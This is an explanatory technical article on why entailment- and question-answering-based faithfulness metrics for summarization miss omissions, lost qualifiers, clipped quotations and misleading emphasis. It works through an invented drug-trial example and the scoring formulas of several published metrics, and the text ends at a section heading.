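# Why entailment-based faithfulness metrics miss omission and decontextualization errors

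## Faithfulness, entailment and the errors in question

Automatic summarization uses a program to condense a source, which may be text or data, into a short text. A faithfulness metric is a second program that scores how well the source supports the summary. Most such metrics check each statement in the summary for support in the source. A summary can pass all these checks and still mislead. It may omit an adverse finding, drop the words "in men" from a claim, or cut the clause that reversed the sense of a quotation. It may also include all the facts but in an order that obscures the most important one.

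*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which people checked clinical notes that AI systems had drafted from medical consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of the errors they found.

### Faithfulness and entailment

Faithfulness is about how a summary relates to its source, whether or not the source is true. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, a survey of more than 40 studies, separate it from factuality, which is agreement with the real world. They call a summary faithful if the source directly supports it "without adding, omitting, or contradicting information". The word "omitting" is odd here, since a summary that omitted nothing would be a copy, and the metrics they describe make little use of it. Question-answering metrics draw questions from the summary and look for the answers in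 the source, while entailment metrics test whether the source entails the summary's content. Both start from the summary. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness more loosely, as accuracy, reliability and alignment with the source. Most metrics measure something narrower than either definition, namely whether the source supports everything the summary contains, regardless of what the summary leaves out.

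"Supports" here usually means "entails". A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, contrasts this strict notion, which comes from linguistics, with the looser one behind the datasets that researchers use to train and test programs. The guidelines for an early and influential dataset told annotators to accept an inference that was very probable, even if not certain. In one pair from that dataset, the first text is "Kessler's team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries", and the second says that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. The official label is "entailed", but the first text does not strictly entail the second, because the team could have interviewed some people twice and reached 60,643 interviews with fewer adults. The inference is harmless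 here, but accepting probable inferences also means accepting small changes of scope, and dropping a qualifier often makes such a change.

Natural language inference (NLI), often called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Poliak gives an example from a widely used dataset, in which a woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. That description entails that she is on the phone, contradicts the statement that she is asleep, and is neutral towards the statement that she is walking her dog, which may or may not be true. A summary is unfaithful if its source is neutral towards it, just as it is if the source contradicts it. For example, a source that describes Boris Becker only as a former professional tennis player for Germany does not entail that he is a Wimbledon champion. A summary that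 added this detail would be unfaithful, even though it would be factual.

### Precision and coverage

Two fractions keep apart what a summary contains and what it lacks:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements in the summary that the source supports}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{important facts of the source that appear in the summary}}{\text{all important facts of the source}}$$

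Faithfulness in the narrow sense is precision, and coverage is also called recall. Both are often counted in atomic claims, which are short statements with one piece of information each that a program produces by splitting up a longer text. Some metrics combine the two fractions. Malin and colleagues describe a kind that extracts facts from both texts and reports a single F1 score, an average that is high only when both precision and recall are high.

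Human raters more often score consistency and relevance separately. *SummEval* (2020), a widely used collection of rated news summaries, has a separate scale for each, along with scales for fluency and coherence. As *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) words these scales, a consistent summary contains only statements that the source entails, while relevance is about the selection of important content. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) defines coverage as poor when someone who read only the summary would be missing several important pieces of information about the event.

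Raters can give a summary full marks for consistency even when it omits details. In an example from *Focus On Facts* (2026), experts gave 5.0 out of 5 for consistency to a summary of a football story about Chelsea and the player Yoshinori Muto, although it omitted details from the article. The paper's semantic similarity model, trained on pairs that preserved every fact, gave the summary a similarity score of only 0.4492, compared with 0.9102 from the base model. *Focus On Facts* describes this "omission penalty" as harmful for summarization, where some omission is normal.

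An omission error is therefore something narrower than an omission. It is the absence of a fact that would change what a reader concludes. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) lists the likely candidates: a decision, a qualification, a numerical detail, or a condition on which the source's meaning depends. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which deals with news previews, applies a similar test and keeps only stories rich enough for an omission to alter how a reader understands them. For hospital records, *OmitEHR* (2026) has a formal version. A function $f_{\text{sal}}$ ranks the sentences $S$ of the record by clinical importance. A second function, $f_{\text{cov}}$, gives a sentence 0 if its content is absent from the summary $B$, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly and 2 if it appears there directly. The candidate omissions are the sentences among the $K$ most important that score 0:

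$$\mathcal{O}(B) = \operatorname{TopK}(S; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{s \in S : f_{\text{cov}}(s, B) = 0\}$$

The result depends on how details are ranked by importance, which is hard to agree on. Fox and colleagues had two leading language models grade the importance of the same clinical details without a written rubric. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.177. With a rubric, agreement was 0.662, though between a different pair of models. Precision needs no such ranking, which is probably part of its appeal.

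### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines a formal standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), for people judging whether a source supports a sentence. A system produces a sentence *s* and points to a source *P*. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

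The hearer judges the sentence's explicature, which is its full literal meaning in its context. Formally, an explicature must make sense with no text before it and be true under exactly the same conditions as the original sentence in its original place. Suppose a user asks a system how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The answer cannot be checked without its context, so the hearer judges the explicature "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The shorter "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not an adequate explicature because it omits the time. The source paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. A hearer who does the subtraction will affirm that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

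Rashkin and colleagues took the term "explicature" from pragmatics, the study of meaning in use. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) give the example of Mary, who explains why John has not repaid her by saying, "He forgot to go to the bank." A hearer reaches the explicature by working out that "he" is John and that the bank is a financial institution, not the side of a river. The hearer also infers that John could not pay *because* he forgot. This is an implicature, something a hearer infers from what a speaker said or left unsaid that is not part of its literal meaning. The formal AIS test considers explicatures but not implicatures.

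In their trials of the standard, Rashkin and colleagues first showed raters the system's output without the source and asked whether they could understand it. They had found that raters are stricter this way, because people who can see the source tend to fill gaps in the output from what they have just read. Raters then saw the source and decided whether it supported all the information in the output. They judged each summary as a whole, because two passages that are each supported can convey something false when put together. On a sample of 200 news articles, a system that builds summaries by selecting sentences from the article passed in 99.4% of the cases that raters could interpret. The reference summaries, which came from highlights written by the journalists, passed in 54.1%. Copying sentences from the source is therefore a very safe way to pass the test, even though copied sentences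 can still mislead.

The instructions to raters go further than the definition. Raters had to reject output that misrepresented the source because it was misleadingly worded or "missing important context", and to ask, as a journalist would, whether the source's author would accept it as accurate. Yet when the task was to write a caption for highlighted cells in a table, they had to accept a caption that ignored those cells if it reported other parts of the table accurately. Under these rules, an omission is an error only if it distorts what remains. The formal definition gives no way to tell when that happens, so raters have to judge for themselves.

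### One source, four summaries

An invented report of a drug trial shows the errors side by side. This is the source:

> In a trial of 412 adults over 65, drug X cut strokes by 20% in men but had no effect in women. Serious bleeding occurred in 9 of 206 patients on the drug and 2 of 206 on placebo. The authors call the result preliminary. Dr Lee, a critic, said the trial "proves the drug works, if you ignore women".

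And these are four summaries of it:

- A (omission): "In a trial of adults over 65, drug X cut strokes by 20% in men."
- B (lost qualifiers): "Drug X cuts strokes by 20%."
- C (out of context): "Dr Lee said the trial 'proves the drug works'."
- D (emphasis): "Drug X cut strokes by 20% in men. That is a fifth of their strokes: where men would otherwise have had five, they had four. The result, which the authors call preliminary, comes from a trial of 412 adults over 65. The drug had no effect in women, and Dr Lee, a critic, said the trial 'proves the drug works, if you ignore women'. Most patients had no serious bleeding, which occurred in 9 of 206 on the drug and 2 of 206 on placebo."

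There were seven more cases of serious bleeding on the drug than on placebo, about one extra case for every 29 patients who took it, but a man of 70 who reads A will conclude that the trial gave him a reason to take the drug and no reason to avoid it. The trial also tested the drug in women and found no effect, but a woman of 70 who reads A may suppose that nobody has tried it in women. If the source has six important facts (who took part, the result in men, the result in women, the bleeding, the authors' caution and Dr Lee's remark), A contains at most two of them, so its coverage is at most a third even though its precision is perfect.

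B omits the qualifiers (words or phrases that limit a claim) "in men", "over 65", "in a trial" and "preliminary". A 45-year-old woman reading it would think the drug lowers her risk by a fifth. B is also wrong about the trial as a whole. If men and women on placebo had equal numbers of strokes, a 20% cut among the men and none among the women would be a 10% cut overall. The overall cut would be 20% only if all the strokes were in men. Human writers lose qualifiers too. In reference notes written by clinicians, Fox and colleagues found a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" recorded as a definite diagnosis.

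From C, a reader learns that an expert vouches for the drug. The expert is a critic, and the remark was a jibe. C is a decontextualization error, a statement that changes or loses its meaning once removed from the text around it. (Decontextualization is also the name of a repair, which rewrites a sentence so that it can stand alone, as the explicature about George Harrison does.)

D has to include every fact, so it is hardly a summary, and its precision and coverage are both perfect. A hurried reader would still conclude that the drug is a success with a reassuring safety record. D states the benefit first and repeats it. The bleeding comes last, after the remark that most patients had none, which is true of both groups and draws attention away from the difference between them. This is misleading emphasis, a false overall impression created by the order, space or wording given to true facts.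 How many readers D would mislead is an empirical question, and a careful reader has all the figures needed to avoid the false impression.

### Missed by definition, missed in practice

Anyone who accepts the source has to accept A and D, so the source entails both, and a perfect entailment checker would pass them. Such a checker misses errors of this kind because of how entailment is defined, and making a checker more accurate would only make it pass such summaries more reliably. Catching A requires measuring coverage or something like it, and even coverage is not enough to catch D. However, a rater who followed the AIS instruction about missing context could well reject A.

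Unlike A, B can be false when the source is true, so a perfect checker would reject it, and no hearer should affirm that *according to the source* drug X cuts strokes by 20%. If a real checker passes B, it has missed an error, and a better checker would help. The error is easy to miss because nearly every word of B comes from the source, and a person who has just read about the men may mentally add "in men" without noticing. Deleting words is sometimes safe and sometimes not. "A trial of 412 adults" entails "a trial of adults", so A can lose the number and stay true, but "cut strokes in men" does not entail "cuts strokes".

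Where C belongs is open to dispute. It is a mixed quotation, a report that puts only part of the reported remark in quotation marks. *Mixed Quotation* (Maier, 2021) gives two conditions, as a first approximation, for such a report to be true: the speaker said what the whole report attributes to them, and the speaker uttered exactly the quoted words. Dr Lee did utter "proves the drug works", so a program that only looks for the quoted words in the source will find all four in order. But Dr Lee qualified the claim, and a speaker who asserts "this holds, if you ignore women" has not asserted that it holds. C therefore fails the first condition and is false, and a checker that passes it has missed the error in practice. Someone who takes quotation marks only as a record of the words uttered would call C true, which makes it an error missed by definition. The journalist's question in the AIS instructions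 supports the first verdict, since Dr Lee would surely object to C.

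## How entailment and question-answering metrics compute a score

Whether a real checker catches the lost qualifiers in B or the clipped quotation in C depends on which parts of the summary and source it compares. Automatic metrics split the summary into pieces, compare each piece with all or part of the source, and combine the results into one number. For the comparison, entailment metrics use an NLI model or a similar classifier, and question-answering metrics use questions and answers.

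The metrics described here date from 2019 to 2024. FactCC, dependency-arc entailment and FEQA now matter mainly as predecessors of later tools, but others are still in use. *QFS-Composer* (2026) uses QAGS and QuestEval to evaluate its summarization system for less resourced languages. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) calls MiniCheck the state of the art among models of about its size. The paper also describes how developers now use entailment scores to produce summaries as well as judge them, either as rewards in training or to choose between possible continuations while a model is writing. Neither use discourages errors that don't lower the score.

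### Classifiers trained on corrupted text: FactCC and dependency arcs

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) first trained BERT, a widely used language model, on a standard NLI dataset and tested it on 503 summary sentences. It scored 51.5%, where guessing scores 50%. NLI datasets mostly pair one short sentence with another, whereas a summary sentence can draw on several parts of an article. So the researchers trained BERT to take the whole article and one summary sentence as input and output "consistent" or "inconsistent".

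FactCC is a classifier trained on examples that a program made from news articles, because labelled examples were too expensive to collect by hand. The program picked sentences at random. To make consistent examples, it left a sentence unchanged or paraphrased it by translating it into another language and back. To make inconsistent ones, it swapped a name, a number or a pronoun for a different one, or added or removed a "not". FactCC scored 74.2%.

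None of these corruptions drops a hedge or a condition. The program also duplicated or deleted random words to imitate the glitches of summarization systems, but it left the labels unchanged. Some sentences that had lost a "may" or an "only" were therefore probably labeled consistent, which may have trained the classifier to ignore such losses.

Dependency-arc entailment works on smaller pieces. A dependency parse represents the grammar of a sentence as arcs, each linking a word to another word that depends on it. In "drug X cut strokes", for example, one arc links "cut" to its object, "strokes". Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, trained a classifier to estimate, for each arc in a summary sentence, whether the source entails the relation that the arc expresses. If the sentence has $n$ arcs and the classifier gives them the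 scores $p_1$ to $p_n$, the sentence gets the mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$ On 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, the correct sentence got the higher score 83.6% of the time. People managed 83.9%.

Strictly, one unsupported arc should be enough to mark a sentence as unfaithful. Goyal and Durrett therefore tried using the lowest arc score, but found it unstable and used the mean instead, so one bad arc in ten lowers the score by at most a tenth. Their later version, in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021), restored the strict rule.

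Neither rule helps much when a qualifier is lost. The arcs of B, "Drug X cuts strokes by 20%", link "cuts" to the drug, the strokes and the 20%, and the source contains all three relations. B has no arc for "in men", and the metric scores only the arcs in B. Goyal and Durrett acknowledge the problem with an extreme example in which the fragment "In the morning" would get a high score against the source "In the morning, he goes jogging".

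The method also skips several types of arc judged to be only weakly tied to meaning. These include the arcs that attach determiners, auxiliary verbs and the words that introduce subordinate clauses, so words like "some", "every", "may", "might" and "if" normally get no score of their own. A word like "may" can still influence the score of a neighbouring arc, because the classifier takes the full sentence as input.

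Both methods depended on artificial errors. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) notes that it is hard to simulate every type of error, and Goyal and Durrett compared the artificial errors with real ones. In one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 60% of the errors made by a leading summarizer of the time were invented information. In longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, most errors came from fusing two sentences or compressing a single one, and compression is also how summaries usually lose qualifiers. The artificial errors resembled neither group, and classifiers trained on them did poorly on real summaries.

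### SummaC and the matrix of sentence pairs

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) went back to ordinary NLI models and argued that they had failed on summaries because the texts were too long. In one of their examples, the last sentence of a summary has no support in the article. A competitive NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91 when it received the whole article and the whole summary. When it received one pair of sentences at a time, it found no article sentence that supported the last summary sentence.

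SummaC therefore splits the source into $M$ sentences and the summary into $N$, and runs the NLI model on every pair. Let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. The simpler of its two versions, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", because the combining step needs no training), takes the best support for each summary sentence and averages:

$$\text{SummaC}_{\text{ZS}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le i \le M} E_{ij}$$

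In the example just mentioned, four source sentences form the rows and three summary sentences the columns:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The column maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the score would be 0.985, so the metric correctly penalizes that sentence. The summary also omits the first and fourth source sentences, whose rows contain nothing above 0.04, but these omissions do not lower the score and would not do so even if one of the omitted sentences reported serious bleeding.

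Taking the maximum can also hide a caveat that appears in a different sentence from the claim it limits. Suppose that a trial report opens with "Drug X cut strokes by 20%" and adds ten lines later, "This effect appeared only in men." A summary repeats the opening sentence. The entry for the opening sentence is close to 1 and the entry for the caveat is low, so the maximum keeps only the first. A perfect checker given the whole report would reject the summary, so this is an error missed in practice. A better NLI model would not help, because the model never receives the two source sentences together. B is an easier case, since the source has "in men" in the same sentence as the 20%.

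Another problem with the maximum, according to Laban and colleagues, is that a single stray high value can decide the result. Their second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column by counting how many values fall into each of several equal-width bins. With five bins, the column for summary sentence 1 (0.02, 0.98, 0.43, 0.00) becomes the list 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A small trained layer with one weight per bin turns these counts into a score for the summary sentence, and the final score is again the mean of the sentence scores. The published version uses 50 bins and was trained on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples.

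On a benchmark of six datasets, SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, against 72.1% for SummaC-ZS. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to good and bad summaries, so guessing scores 50%.) Using the full column of entailment values still helps little with a distant caveat, because the caveat adds just one more low value to the dozens from unrelated sentences. The probability of contradiction might distinguish the caveat from those sentences, but when Laban and colleagues added it to their best model, balanced accuracy fell to 74.0%.

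### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore, from 2023, still uses the maximum and the mean but compares larger pieces of text. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the summary into sentences. A classifier trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks scores every sentence against every chunk. AlignScore then takes the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. If a caveat is in the same chunk as the claim it limits, the classifier now receives both together, but a caveat in another chunk still cannot lower the score.

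The classifier's score can change erratically with small differences in the text. Changing "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a sentence about Napoleon's wife only lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.97, but changing "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a sentence about mountains lowered it from 0.98 to 0.02. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi got better results by training on a cleaned tenth of the data plus examples with altered names and numbers.

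Their comparison also suggests that some older metrics are poor at detecting small errors. They report AUROC, the chance that a metric ranks a random good summary above a random bad one, where guessing would score 50%. One of their benchmarks, SummEdits, consists of summaries in which a language model has made small changes, some of which introduce errors. On this benchmark, SummaC scored 59.6% and QuestEval 57.6%, while QAFactEval reached 69.4% and AlignScore 80.6%. Dropping a qualifier is also a small change, so these results give little reason to trust SummaC or QuestEval to detect it.

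*MiniCheck* (2024) concentrates on the training data. Its classifier $M$ takes a document and one summary sentence and returns 1 if the document supports everything in the sentence, and 0 otherwise. If there are several documents $D_{i,1}, D_{i,2}, \dots$ for a sentence $c_i$, the verdict is

$$\max_j M(D_{i,j}, c_i)$$

so one supporting document is enough, whatever the others contain. The sentence goes in alone, without the sentences before it.

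To teach the classifier to check every fact in a sentence, the developers had GPT-3.5 split human-written claims into atomic claims. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only together, and then a document containing all these pairs. Removing one sentence produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. A second procedure created similar examples from real documents. Together, the procedures yielded about 14,000 examples. A small model trained on these and 21,000 more from an existing NLI dataset matched GPT-4, then a leading model, at a four-hundredth of the cost.

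These examples make the classifier sensitive to words that are missing from the source. But the procedure also trains it to accept claims with words left out, by merging every subset of a claim's atomic claims into a shorter claim and labeling it as supported by the original document. This label is correct as long as each atomic claim is true by itself. But suppose that GPT-3.5 splits "drug X cut strokes by 20% in men" into "drug X cut strokes by 20%" and "the effect was in men". The first part then enters training as a supported claim, although it differs from B only in tense. How often this happens depends on how GPT-3.5 splits the claims.

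### Questions drawn from the summary: FEQA, QAGS and QAFactEval

A question-answering metric first selects some words in the summary to serve as answers. One model writes a question for each answer, and another model answers the question from the source. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, FEQA, from 2020, compares the answer found in the source with the one selected from the summary. It uses F1, which here measures shared words and is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with no word in common.

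QAGS, from the same year, answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, take ten named entities and noun phrases from the summary, generate up to 100 questions, filter out the bad ones and keep the 20 most probable. Their illustration is a garbled summary of a rugby match, with three questions:

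| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | none | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | six matches | six matches | 1 |

The QAGS score is the mean, which is one third for these three questions. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the score correlated with human judgments of consistency at 0.55, nearly twice the correlation of the best measure based on word overlap. On one-sentence BBC summaries, the correlation was only 0.17.

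In theory, a summary gets the highest QAGS score when all of its information is in the source, and Wang, Cho and Lewis point out that a copy of the entire source would get full marks. QAGS therefore measures precision, as FEQA does, and generates no questions about facts that the summary leaves out.

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested alternatives for each step of this procedure and combined the best into *QAFactEval*. The metric draws all its questions from the summary, uses noun phrases as answers, and discards any question that the answering model cannot answer from the summary. A question with no answer in the source scores 0. Otherwise, a trained model rates how close the two answers are in meaning, instead of counting shared words. For the source "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary "The Knicks beat the Bucks.", the question is "Who did the Knicks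 beat?" The source answer, "the Rockets", scores 0.20 against the summary's answer, "the Bucks". An NLI model also detects this error, giving the summary a support score of at most 0.08. On the SummaC benchmark, QAFactEval improved on earlier question-answering metrics by 14% on average.

### Why these questions rarely test a hedge or a condition

All these pipelines choose names, nouns or noun phrases as answers. For B, the candidates are "drug X", "strokes" and "20%". The questions would be roughly "What cuts strokes by 20%?", "What does drug X cut by 20%?" and "By how much does drug X cut strokes?" The source gives the same three answers, so B gets a perfect score. The question "In whom does drug X cut strokes?" would have exposed the problem, but a pipeline can generate that question only if the summary contains an answer to it.

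Populations and dates are nouns, so question-answering metrics can catch a wrong one, though not a missing one. If a summary changed "in men" to "in women", the question "In whom did the drug work?" could get two different answers. Even a changed hedge or condition is hard to catch, because "may", "if" and "preliminary" are not noun phrases and no question has them as its answer. If the source says that drug X may cut strokes and the summary says that it does, the answer to "What does drug X cut?" is "strokes" in both.

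A question-answering metric may only partly detect a changed quantifier. Suppose "some patients improved" becomes "all patients improved". If the two answers to "Who improved?" are "some patients" and "all patients", they share one word of two, and F1 is 0.5. Averaged over 20 questions, this lowers the score by 0.025. If the answering model returns just "patients" both times, the score does not change.

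A yes-or-no question such as "Is the result certain?" would test a hedge directly, but these pipelines can't generate it because its answer isn't a noun phrase. Goyal and Durrett noted in 2020 that question-based methods focus on noun phrases and names. Malin and colleagues similarly note that these methods suit facts stated directly in the text and are weaker when a summary restates things more abstractly.

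### QuestEval's second direction

QuestEval also asks questions in the other direction. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, compute a precision score much as QAGS does. They then generate questions from the source and look for the answers in the summary:

$$\text{Rec}(D,S) = \frac{\sum_{q} W(q,D)\,\bigl(1 - Q_A(\epsilon \mid S, q)\bigr)}{\sum_{q} W(q,D)}$$

Here $D$ is the source, $S$ the summary and $q$ a question drawn from the source. $Q_A(\epsilon \mid S,q)$ is the probability that the summary contains no answer to $q$, and $W(q,D)$ weights the question by its importance. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$.

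The weights come from a classifier trained on news articles with human-written summaries. In training, a question counted as important if the human summary answered it, so $W$ estimates what a news editor would have included.

The score of summary A, which reports the benefit in men and nothing about women or bleeding, depends heavily on this estimate. Suppose the pipeline draws four questions from the source: what the drug cut by 20%, in whom it had no effect, what occurred in 9 of 206 patients, and who criticized the trial. A answers only the first. With equal weights, its recall is 0.25 and its precision is 1, which gives a final score of 0.40. Now suppose the classifier gives the first question a weight of 0.9 and each of the others 0.1. Recall rises to 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and the final score to 0.86. How much A is penalized for omitting the bleeding thus depends on whether editors of past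 news stories tended to mention side effects. Scialom and colleagues note that importance is relative, and give the example of a buyer and a seller who look for different things in the same contract.

The recall score also checks only whether the summary has *an* answer, not whether the answer is right. This was deliberate, because comparing shared words would find no match between "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics". Recall partly helps catch dropped qualifiers. For example, the trial report could naturally lead to the question "In whom did drug X cut strokes by 20%?", which B does not answer. But this omission is penalized in the same way as leaving out the number of participants, and the penalty is larger only if the question has a higher weight. Recall can also miss a dropped "may", because a summary without the word still answers "What may drug X cut?"

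Scialom and colleagues checked each direction against human ratings from *SummEval*. The table gives correlations:

| Version of QuestEval | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the summary only | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| Questions from the source only | 0.305 | 0.376 |
| Both, with learned weights | 0.420 | 0.392 |

Adding the source questions makes QuestEval better at measuring relevance and slightly worse at measuring consistency. Fabbri and colleagues object to source questions because the resulting score may conflate the two qualities.

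The SummaC benchmark happens to test the second direction, because Laban and colleagues counted omissions as inconsistencies in one of its six datasets, Polytope. QuestEval scored 70.3% on Polytope and SummaC-Conv scored 62.7%. On no other dataset was QuestEval significantly better than the SummaC metrics. It probably did better here because it draws questions from the source, since Laban and colleagues ran it without its weights and no other metric in the comparison checked for missing content. Fabbri and colleagues later relabelled the summaries with omissions as consistent, because they are mostly accurate extracts. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi removed the dataset. Both decisions follow from defining faithfulness as precision, and after them, detecting omissions could no longer improve a metric's score on this benchmark.

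### Stress tests on long documents

Most of these metrics were designed for news articles of a few hundred words. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six of them on much longer sources: science fiction stories (about 5,200 tokens on average), European Court of Human Rights judgments (14,400) and sets of computer science papers (16,300). The six were both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, a larger MiniCheck model, BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore measures the probability that a summarization model assigns to the summary given the source, and UniEval uses a trained model to answer questions about the summary's quality.

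They had GPT-4o rewrite each summary in seven ways that should leave its faithfulness alone, and compared the scores before and after. A reliable metric should hardly move. These are the mean scores for the legal summaries under the four edits with the largest effects:

| Metric | Original | Rephrased with negations | Made more concise | Paraphrased | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
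| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The three other edits (synonyms, simpler sentences and a smaller vocabulary) moved no score by more than 0.09.

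Negation lowered scores the most. This edit replaces a statement with a logically equivalent one, as when "the court accepted the claim" becomes "the court did not reject the claim". The scores of MiniCheck and UniEval, otherwise the steadiest of the six metrics, fell by half or more on the legal summaries and steeply on the other two collections. Part of the drop may be justified, because no human checked GPT-4o's rewrites, and "did not reject" can be weaker than "accepted". But if most of the rewrites are sound, a summary that faithfully uses phrases like "did not rule out" and "found no evidence that", which are common ways to avoid overstating a claim, risks a lower score than one that makes a blunt assertion.

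Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised the scores of five out of six metrics. This is expected, at least for SummaC and AlignScore, because they average sentence scores, and a copied sentence has nearly perfect support, which raises the mean. A writer could therefore raise a weak summary's score by padding it with sentences copied from the source.

Mujahid and colleagues also sorted summary sentences by their average similarity to all the sentences in the source. Sentences with high average similarity tend to be general statements whose evidence is spread over the document. For the stories and the judgments, these sentences got lower scores than specific ones, with the sharpest drops in AlignScore and BARTScore. For the computer science papers, the trend often reversed, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. A general statement such as "the evidence was mixed"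 may be needed to keep a summary from misleading, but these metrics have the most difficulty verifying that kind of sentence in a long judgment.

Because most of the metrics cannot take in a document of this length, the test gave them excerpts. For each summary sentence $s_j$, a program finds the $K$ most similar source sentences and adds $w$ neighbouring sentences on each side of every one, which gives the snippets $d^{(w)}_{j,1}, \dots, d^{(w)}_{j,K}$. The metric $\mathcal{M}$ scores the summary sentence against each snippet, and the best score counts:

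$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \mathcal{M}\bigl(s_j, d^{(w)}_{j,k}\bigr)$$

This procedure can miss an omitted caveat in two ways. Suppose the summary reads "Drug X cut strokes by 20%", but page 30 of the source says that the women in the trial did not benefit. The search favours passages about strokes and percentages, so it may never retrieve that remark. If it retrieves the remark in a separate snippet from the supporting passage, taking the maximum score discards it, as with SummaC's matrix. Only a caveat within $w$ sentences of the supporting passage is certain to reach the metric along with that passage. Even a perfect entailment checker would pass the summary if it had to judge each snippet separately.

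Wider snippets should reduce the problem. Going from $w=0$ to $w=2$ raised AlignScore's mean for the original legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60, while the two SummaC scores rose by at most 0.03. Given the full judgment, which fits within its input limit, MiniCheck scored the same summaries at 0.84. More context therefore helps a metric recognize sentences that the source supports. None of the seven edits removed a caveat, so these results don't establish whether more context also helps a metric reject a sentence whose caveat is missing.

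## Why leaving something out does not count against a summary

If a metric misses a caveat because the caveat is too far away in the source to be included in the input, a longer input can partly solve the problem. No such fix exists for omissions like the one in summary A, because a summary that the source entails is still entailed after sentences are deleted from it.

### The deletion argument

Treat a summary as the joint claim that all its sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are true, and suppose that the source $D$ entails it. The full summary in turn entails any version with a sentence missing, since whoever accepts all the sentences accepts each of them:

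$$D \models s_1 \wedge \dots \wedge s_n \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_1 \wedge \dots \wedge s_n \models s_1 \wedge \dots \wedge s_{n-1}$$

Entailment is transitive, so if the source $D$ entails a summary, and the summary entails a version of itself with one sentence removed, then $D$ entails the shortened version too. This holds for any sentence, and the step can be repeated until nothing is left. The source trivially entails the empty summary, which makes no claim and so cannot be false. A perfect checker that passes a full account of the drug trial must therefore also pass an account that leaves out the women, the bleeding, or both.

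The argument applies only to deleting whole sentences, because deleting words inside a sentence can make its claim stronger, as deleting "in men" did in B. It also requires the remaining sentences to keep their meaning. If a summary reads "Dr Smith ran the trial. Dr Lee reviewed it. She found no benefit in women", deleting the second sentence makes "she" refer to Dr Smith instead of Dr Lee. The shorter text makes a new claim, which a perfect checker should reject.

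Within those limits, deletion can turn a rejected summary into an accepted one but never the reverse. Editors often want this, since cutting an invented sentence is a good repair, but cutting a true and important sentence also carries no penalty.

### Taking the minimum or the mean

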